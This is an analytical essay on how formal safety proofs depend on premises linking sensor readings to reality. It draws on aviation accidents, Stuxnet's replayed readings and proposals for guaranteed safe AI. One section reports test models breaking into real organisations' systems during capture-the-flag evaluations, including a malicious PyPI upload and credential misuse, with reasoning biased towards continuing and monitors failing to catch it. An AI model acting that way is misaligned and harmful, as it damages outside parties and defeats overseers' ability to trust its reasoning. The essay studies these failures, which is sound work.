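A storm front was crossing the airport as the aircraft arrived. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than usual, as their manual allowed. The tower last reported the wind as coming from ahead and to the right, but it had shifted to come from behind, and at touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilots banked to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right gear touched first.

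| Seconds after first contact | Metres from the start of the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | The right shock absorber compresses |
| 4 | 1,113 | The pilots have set the reversers to full |
| 9 | 1,525 | The left shock absorber compresses |
| 11 | 1,680 | The spoilers are fully open |
| 13 | 1,830 | The wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | The reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | The aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

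The pilots felt the first contact and thought both landing gears had touched down. The flight recorder marked the left gear as down only when the gear's shock absorber had compressed far enough to close a switch. The investigators were therefore also relying on a sensor reading, and the left tyres may have touched the water before the switch closed.

The two shock absorbers together needed a load of 12.6 tonnes, about a fifth of the aircraft's weight. At that speed the wings were still carrying most of the weight. Opening the spoilers would have shifted that weight onto the wheels, but they stayed shut because the wheels were carrying too little. The condition on wheel speed did not open them either. Wheels on a film of water may be slow to spin up, and the Main Commission thinks the tyres were probably aquaplaning from the start.

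The nine seconds probably mattered. After the left gear was down, the aircraft slowed by an average of 2.1 metres per second every second. If it had slowed at that rate from first contact, it would have needed about 1,800 metres to stop, and it had 2,030. The estimate is rough because tyres grip a wet runway less well at higher speeds.

Jackson and Zave's rule W, S ⊢ R shows where the reasoning failed. For the spoilers and reversers, the requirement (R) and the domain knowledge (W) each have two parts.

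- **R₁:** in the air, the devices stay shut.
- **R₂:** on the runway, the devices open when the pilots select them.
- **S:** the devices open exactly when the pilots have selected them and the readings meet the conditions.
- **W₁:** in the air, the readings never meet the conditions.
- **W₂:** on the runway, the readings always meet the conditions. **This premise was false for nine seconds.**

R₁ follows from W₁ and S, and R₂ follows from W₂ and S. The aircraft obeyed S throughout. The accident did not require a faulty sensor, since the left shock absorber really had not compressed. As with the moonrise at Thule, people were wrong about what a correct reading meant.

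Lower thresholds would have made W₂ safer to assume and W₁ riskier. Wan and colleagues describe this trade-off between refusing safe actions and admitting unsafe ones. Here there is no harmless default, because keeping the reversers shut is safe in the air but not on a short stretch of wet runway. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus look into an emergency control that would work whatever the sensors indicated. Such a control would let the pilots act on their own view of the runway, but R₁ would then depend on the pilots.

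The official report mentions no formal proof. Proving that the software implemented S would not have prevented the accident, because the software did implement S. Trying to prove R₂ might have helped, since somebody would have had to write down W₂, and a pilot who lands in crosswinds could then have objected to it.

The Main Commission, which investigated the accident, attributes it mainly to the crew's decisions after the windshear warning, and lists the design among the factors that affected their actions. The cockpit display showed the tailwind, and the crew could still have aborted the landing.

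### Three Mile Island, the 737 MAX and Stuxnet

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water. The President's Commission on the accident found that an indicator light had added to the confusion in the control room. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

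In the notation of Parnas and Madey, the light showed o, the output of the computer or circuit, but the operators needed c, the position of the valve. The finding mentions no formal proof, but one could have proved that the light matched the signal, and that proof would have held throughout the accident. To prove that the light matched the valve, engineers would have had to assume that the valve always moves as the signal directs. They had reason to doubt this, because the plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. A sensor on the valve itself would have been more useful than either proof.

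The 737 MAX had a sensor that measured the right quantity, but its readings were wrong. Two of these Boeing aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), false data from a single sensor had activated a program called MCAS. This program pushes the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is too high. When a pilot used a switch to correct the movement, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Each push moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of how far earlier pushes had moved it.

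The sensor on the Indonesian aircraft was a replacement that had left a repair shop with the wrong calibration, and neither the shop nor the mechanics who installed it noticed. A constant error like this is hard to find from the readings alone, as with the tank gauge that always reads 5 litres too low. As a remedy, operators eventually had to hold the vane of each sensor at a known angle and check the reading before any 737 MAX returned to service, much as one would check the tank gauge with a dipstick.

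MCAS used one sensor although the aircraft had two. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that engineers had classed MCAS as non-hazardous, and a single sensor is acceptable if a wrong reading can only cause something harmless. This classification relied on an assumption about pilots. A congressional investigation quoted by AirInsight found that Boeing expected them to deal with any malfunction, although they were largely unaware that MCAS existed.

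The evidence for that premise was thin even after the first crash. On the same aircraft's previous flight, the crew had met the same fault, switched off the motor that moves the stabilizer, and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could do the same, but the second aircraft crashed four months later.

The new version of MCAS uses both sensors and can stay off when they disagree, whichever of them is wrong. It also pushes the nose down only once for each period of high readings, and can move the stabilizer only a limited distance.

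None of these accounts reports a formal proof of MCAS. A proof that the program responded correctly to its sensor could have been valid on both flights. A proof that MCAS pushes the nose down only at a high angle of attack would have had to assume a limit on that sensor's error. Stating that assumption would not have corrected the calibration, but it would have shown reviewers how much depended on a single sensor.

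In the Stuxnet attack, the control program could receive false readings even when every sensor was accurate. Stuxnet was malware aimed at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses an early version that attacked the system protecting the plant's centrifuges. A moderate rise in gas pressure puts extra stress on their fast-spinning rotors, so a controller monitors the pressure and opens an exhaust valve when the pressure passes a set point.

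Stuxnet placed its own code between this controller's program and the equipment. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop, so the program and the operators' screens received normal readings during the attack. The original program kept running but had no connection to the real sensors and valves. Langner's *417 attack code doing the man in the middle on the plc* (2010) explains that this was easy because other code could overwrite the part of memory where the controller stored its inputs.

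This version of Stuxnet was meant to break machines while operators watched normal readings. People often describe Stuxnet as having done so, but nobody outside the plant knows whether this version succeeded. Langner calls the outcome unclear, and Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program* quotes him as saying that the results of the pressure attack are unknown.

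Langner describes no formal proof of the plant's software. A proof that the program opens the valve at high readings would have remained valid during the attack. A monitor given the same replayed inputs would not have detected the attack either. But the false premise, that the stored inputs come from the sensors, is largely about software, so a proof could have helped more here than at Warsaw. Engineers could try to prove that no other program can overwrite the inputs. They would still need a premise about who can load code onto the controller, since the attackers had inserted theirs into its main program.

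### Test models on the real internet

A false premise about a test environment was central to a recent AI case. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts included a statement that the model was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests had left the internet connection open.

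The requirement was that no outsider be harmed. The prompts didn't limit where the model could search for the flag, so meeting this requirement depended on the premise that the model could reach only simulated machines. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

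Neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions a formal proof of isolation. Engineers can prove that a network, as described, has no route to the internet, but this network did not match its description. Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine would have been quicker and more informative than such a proof. Anthropic lists checking every access path beforehand among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner.

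What the model wrote also differed from what it took to be true. In July Anthropic said that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, because Claude had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong, having rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident with edits that made the real setting clearer. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, given single outputs from the incident without the history, were much more likely to identify them as coming from a real system. Anthropic now describes the reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let the task continue.

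A model's written reasoning is therefore a kind of sensor reading, and the model's internal state can differ from it, so correcting the prompt might not have been enough. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which judge a model by its written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. Of the other models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise, while an internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

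### How far accidents are evidence

Investigators write reports about landings that go wrong. The aircraft that crashed at Warsaw had completed 6,721 flights, and no comparable report covers the times its braking conditions worked or kept the reversers shut in the air. The cases show that premises linking readings to the world can fail with serious results, but they don't show how often this happens. Hindsight also makes the false premise look more obvious than it was to designers who had hundreds of other premises to consider.

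Accidents also usually have several causes. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, only one of which was the reliance on one sensor. They defined contributing factors as things whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

Anthropic's search comes closer to a count because it also covered tests in which nothing went wrong. The company first reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three of the four incidents. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found all four and no others as severe. Most of those transcripts did not come from comparable tests, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful estimate of risk.

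A more important limit is that none of the five cases involved a reported proof about states, so they are not evidence that verified systems fail as often as unverified ones. They are evidence about how engineers reason from readings to the world, a step that a proof would still have left to the same engineers.

### What published guarantees assume

The survey by Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin starts from published guarantees rather than from failures. It covers 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, with 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from these papers.

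1. They looked for statements of guarantees and the conditions behind them, using phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as well as "assume". For each assumption they recorded the quotation, a paraphrase, an attempt at a formula, the guarantee it supports and what the paper says will happen if it fails.
2. They sorted the assumptions under 14 tags, such as "sensing" or "timing", revising the list until new cases fitted it. An assumption could have several tags. A limit on the delay of a camera system, for instance, counts under both timing and perception.
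3. They grouped the tags into four categories and counted which kinds of assumption support which kinds of guarantee.

To check consistency, two people coded a sample of 10–20%. The 423 assumptions received 637 tags in all.

| Category | What it includes | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Abstractions, the model's fit to the system, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, people, faults and attacks, simulators and other fixed tools | 19.0% |
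| Physical | Physics, actuators, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

The last share amounts to about 54 tags. Even if each were on a different paper, about 50 of the 104 papers would have no recorded assumption about sensing or perception. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety than for feasibility or performance.

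Li and colleagues infer that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so. A proof that gives the controller the true state x assumes a perfect sensor, but the paper may contain no statement of this assumption for a surveyor to extract. They contrast this with a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay on missing measurements, which explicitly assumes that at most k measurements are missing in any m consecutive steps. With m = 5 and k = 1, an engineer could check a sensor's log to see whether any five consecutive steps had more than one missing measurement.

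The survey's method may explain some of the low share. The largest tag, "system abstraction", accounts for 35.5% of the total, and Li and colleagues warn that it may include assumptions that belong under sensing or perception. Their keywords and their focus on explicit guarantees probably also left perception research under-represented, and authors may omit assumptions to meet a page limit. It is plausible that sensing assumptions are often left implicit, but the 8.5% figure does not measure how often.

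The survey also contains little about two of the premises that failed in the accidents. The premise that a valve obeys its signal would come under actuation, and the premise that nobody has replaced the inputs would come under faults and tampering. Each of these tags accounts for less than 6% of the total. The figure for tampering is low partly because the survey deliberately excluded security research.

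Nor does a stated assumption have to be true. The survey counts what papers say and did not test any of the systems.

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state limits on noise, delay and missing data, and report how the guarantee changes as the limits loosen. The proof about the robot that has to stop in time already does this for position error.

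## Proposals to prove AI systems safe against a world model

Published guarantees often leave part of their world model unstated. One family of proposals for advanced AI, called guaranteed safe AI, would require developers to write down the whole model so that others can examine it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests cannot justify enough confidence in a very capable system, because testers may miss serious failures and a deceptive system might behave well only when it detects a test.

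### Guaranteed safe AI

A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier calculates how well the AI meets the specification in the world model. It can check the AI's whole policy, or it can check a single output, such as a plan, before anyone acts on that output. The AI may remain a black box.

Dalrymple and colleagues define the parts as follows.

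- A policy π takes all past observations and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and gives one or more probability distributions over the next state and the observation that comes with it.
- A specification ψ gives a number between 0 and 1 for each policy and model.
- A verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

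For the tank, ψ(π, m) could be the probability that the water stays below 100 litres for a year. The policy has access only to the gauge, but the specification refers to the water, so the theorem is about states, as Dalrymple and colleagues intend. They point out that without a world model, people can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what happens as a result.

This is a conditional guarantee about states. Its assumption about sensing is part of m, which determines the readings that can occur in each state. If the gauge in m errs by at most 2 litres, the verifier will approve a controller that floods the floor when the real gauge sticks.

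The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Each part has its own scale, so equal numbers in the same row do not mean equal strength.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
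| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to follow from the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | An automatic search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal activity |
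| 6 | – | Handwritten and comprehensive | A random search that would cover every case if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

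Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. Their top level for world models, level 5, requires a guarantee to hold in every possible world. This suits specifications about a program's own outputs but is less useful for a system with sensors. For example, no controller can keep the tank below 100 litres in every possible world, since in some worlds the tank has a second pipe.

If a level 4 specification relies on a neural network to decide which states count as "a person is harmed", the theorem guarantees only that the network will not apply that label. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies for people's judgment may match it in normal situations but not once a capable system optimises for them.

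### Allowing for errors in the model

The definition lets m give several probability distributions because some uncertainty is hard to express as a single probability. Nobody has an accurate model of how a particular pedestrian will behave, but engineers can list a wide range of behaviours and require the system to be safe under each. A wider range makes the proof harder to find, but it is more likely to include what the pedestrian actually does.

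Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple rule for a model that may be wrong. Suppose the chance that it goes wrong at any step, if it has been right so far, is at most ε. A policy that is safe in the model is then safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guarantee is 37%. A guarantee of 99% over the same period needs an ε of about 1 in 100,000. The rule quantifies doubt about the model, but somebody has to find ε by comparing the model with the world.

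The proposal therefore includes a monitor that looks for signs during use that the model is inaccurate, and a backup controller that takes over if the monitor finds any. Developers can also approve a system for a short period and verify it again before extending its use. The monitor works from sensor readings, so it would still miss a gauge with a constant error.

### Competing theories of the world

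Another way to handle uncertainty is to keep many world models and act on the most worrying one that remains plausible. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of harm under this approach. Each world model is a theory i with a starting probability P(i), which Bayes' rule updates to P(i | Z) as data Z arrive. Let i\* be the true theory.

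1. If the data really come from i\*, the expected value of 1/P(i\* | Z) never rises from one step to the next. A standard inequality then limits to δ the chance that it ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value.
2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability therefore never falls below δP(i\*), however long the data run.
3. Suppose the system discards only theories whose probability has fallen below α, where α is less than δP(i\*). It then keeps the true theory throughout, with probability at least 1 − δ.
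4. While it keeps the true theory, the real probability that an action causes harm is at most the highest probability that any remaining theory gives.

In the example of the tank with the unchanging gauge, suppose that each opening of the inlet adds exactly 3 litres unless the supply pipe is blocked. The designers assign a probability of 98% to "everything works", 1% to "the gauge is stuck at 60" and 1% to "the pipe is blocked". After one opening, the reading is still 60, which rules out "everything works". The other two theories now have a probability of 50% each and stay there because they predict the same readings. With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005, so the system keeps both. Under the stuck-gauge theory, the fourteenth opening would certainly make the tank overflow, so the system refuses to open the inlet again.

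The method does not determine which theory is true, but it is cautious in exactly the case where readings cannot settle the matter. (The paper also has a weaker limit, which multiplies each theory's predicted harm by its current probability and divides by δP(i\*). Here it comes to 1,000, which is no limit at all on a probability.)

The guarantee depends on the true theory being on the list with a probability above zero. If the designers had left out the stuck gauge, only the blocked pipe would remain. The calculated risk would be zero, and the controller would keep opening the inlet until the tank overflowed. The designers must also choose α without knowing which theory is true, so α has to be small enough for any theory they take seriously. Each theory needs a definition of harm as well.

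### Hardware that reveals tampering

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose formal limits on an AI's actions, reasoning that its computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. The AI would have to prove that each action it recommends respects the limits, and cheap, reliable hardware would check the proof. People would not need to understand the AI, since checking a proof does not require trusting whatever produced it.

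Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips they run on. The plan, as Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, therefore begins with simple "provably compliant" parts, including sensors, actuators, memory and processors. Each part would have a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Larger systems would combine these parts and their proofs. One suggested sensor erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it.

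A gauge could sign every reading and its time with a secret key, and the controller could reject anything unsigned. This would block attacks like Stuxnet's, which replayed old readings. It would not help if dirt jammed the gauge's float or someone put a photograph in front of a camera, because a signature is evidence that a reading came from the right sensor, not that it matches the actual state. A proof that the sensor would reveal every failure would have to cover physical faults such as a jammed float as well as intruders.

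### What ARIA has changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools for this kind of proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through "gatekeepers" that check its output.

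ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its cyber-physical applications, although first-phase projects continue. Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

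ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, due to end in late 2027, now concentrates on an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs. The programme lists 22 theory projects, whose task includes defining languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. A certificate is meant to establish that a controller combined with a world model meets its specification, the theorem that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. One applied team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI tools.

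The first applications will mostly be in cybersecurity. The latest funding call from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will attack each verified system. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a good precedent. Ammann reports that its verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter.

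This change makes success more likely but less informative about the physical world. Dalrymple named a firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration. A firewall's computer directly receives the data packets it handles, so a proof about it does not need most of the sensing assumptions that a proof about a tank or a car requires. The demonstration would test the proof tools well but the world models only weakly.

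Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is developing ways for people to audit these, as well as monitors that compare incoming observations with the model. She also notes that people who receive a proof need a reason to believe it describes the system in front of them. For example, a proof about a machine's design does not cover a machine whose circuit board somebody has altered.

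### A claim that lasting certification is impossible

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify that a general, self-modifying AI will stay safe. Gumbau Mezquita treats a program as a function from inputs to outputs and a safety property as a set of acceptable functions.

1. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns any property of this kind that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program ever finishes, which Turing proved impossible.
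2. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its successor. Suppose that what the successor does depends only on what the original does, not on how its code is written.
3. "The successor is safe exactly when the original is" is then also a property of the original's function. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and a program that never answers stays unsafe, some programs have this property and others lack it.
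4. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its status.

This theorem is correct, but it does not imply Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that certification can last only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing. A problem that no algorithm can solve for every program may be easy to solve for a particular one.

Suppose a tank controller counts as safe if it always answers and its answer is "shut" at every reading of 95 or more. Let Φ choose the successor by running the controller at a reading of 94:

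- if the answer is "open", the successor opens the inlet only below 94;
- if the answer is "shut", the successor opens it only below 95;
- if the answer is "half open", the successor always opens it fully;
- if there is no answer, the successor never answers either.

The theorem applies to this Φ because Φ makes some safe controllers unsafe, namely those that half-open the inlet at 94. But a controller that starts with a threshold of 95 keeps switching between 95 and 94, so its behaviour never settles. A short proof by induction shows that every version of it is safe.

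Designers can build systems with a proof in mind and reject any they cannot prove safe, so they do not need an algorithm that judges every possible program. This approach also rejects some safe systems. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest, for example, replacing neural networks with ordinary software that is easier to verify. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system limited to a small, fixed set of rewrites, though such a system would be less able to improve itself.

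The preprint also argues that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the AI it supervises, and so needs a supervisor itself. This argument does not apply to a system that must supply proofs, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, however hard it was to find.

In the preprint, limited "observation" means that a verifier has access only to the program's outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. A rewrite of the program can change its output on other inputs without changing the test results. Gumbau Mezquita extends this weakness of testing to every verifier that finishes in a finite time, but a verifier that examines the code doesn't have it. The one-line proof about the tank's controller covers every reading because it uses the rule in the program instead of trying readings one by one.

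The preprint's safety properties relate inputs to outputs, so even a perfect verifier for them would provide guarantees only about sensor readings.

### Missing models and missing data

Other critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Their standard example is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that it never produces anything harmful, a verifier would need a model of how any sequence might affect a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a body has roughly 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software researcher, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

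Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, attributes some of the scepticism to misunderstandings about how physics and experiments together produce engineering models. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, argue that current physics is completely accurate within certain domains, so a model proved to follow from it would be trustworthy as long as the specification also kept the system within those domains. They expect this to require an immense amount of computation.

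They also concede that perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply, so people have to infer them from observations. Likewise, physics determines how fast the tank's level rises when the inlet is open, but not how much water is there now or whether the float is stuck. Better physics improves how the world model describes change, but the starting state still has to come through sensors.

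A narrower specification avoids some of the difficulty. One example in the 2024 proposal is a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are defined by a list of forbidden sequences, the proof needs no model of the body, because the program only has to compare each order with the list. Such a machine would be valuable, but its guarantee would cover only the orders, and a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed would pass. The critics' objection still applies to a more ambitious version in the same paper, which would assess any sequence with a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

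Hatfield-Dodds makes two broader criticisms. First, even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. This is a problem for proofs about the model's own workings, but much less so for checking a plan the model has produced. Second, a world model only shifts the problem to convincing someone that it matches reality. He prefers analysing the specific threats directly, although he supports formal verification as one method among several.

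Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reply, because an expert can reject a premise that is written down, as with the radar at Thule. But a model of a whole economy could contain thousands of premises, and checking them might be harder than Hatfield-Dodds's direct analysis.

Proponents also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because someone planning harm needs an accurate model of only one route to it and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a proof of safety needs a model that covers every route.

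### Proofs that rest on measured failure rates

Some premises about the world are narrow enough to measure. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* uses this to defend conditional proofs, and presents a three-layer plan for a car.

- A verified operating-system kernel rules out certain software faults.
- Verified code allows only manoeuvres that obey a formal set of driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A neural network may choose among them.
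- Engineers measure how often the sensors fail, as they do for other hardware.

The driving rules come with a proof that a car that follows them will not cause a crash if its sensor data are correct and other road users behave lawfully. So if the sensors give dangerously wrong data on at most one journey in a million, and the other premises hold, the car will cause a crash on at most one journey in a million. Engineers can therefore assess the risk of crashes by studying the sensors, before anybody is hurt.

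A formal guarantee about sensor readings can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a car detects obstacles with a camera and a radar, and its verified software brakes if either reports one. If a sensor detects about 3,000 obstacles without a miss, that shows with 95% confidence that it misses at most one in a thousand. If the two sensors fail independently, both miss the same obstacle at most once in a million. Testing the pair directly to that standard would take about 3 million obstacles. Dalrymple and colleagues reason the same way about redundant parts, and their argument also depends on independence. If heavy snow blinds both sensors, the rate at which both miss could be close to one in a thousand.

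Measured failure rates are the best-supported link between model and world in these proposals, because the evidence comes from the sensors that the car will use. Like the error limits from conformal prediction, the rates hold only for conditions similar to those of the tests. An attacker can create conditions that no test included, for instance by altering a stop sign so that the car does not recognise it.

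*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* replies that nobody blames a human driver when someone has removed a stop sign, and that the law can punish the attacker. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, and it fits a specification that requires only that the car not cause a crash. A guarantee that passengers will not be in a crash, whoever causes it, needs a different theorem, with premises about every other driver on the road.
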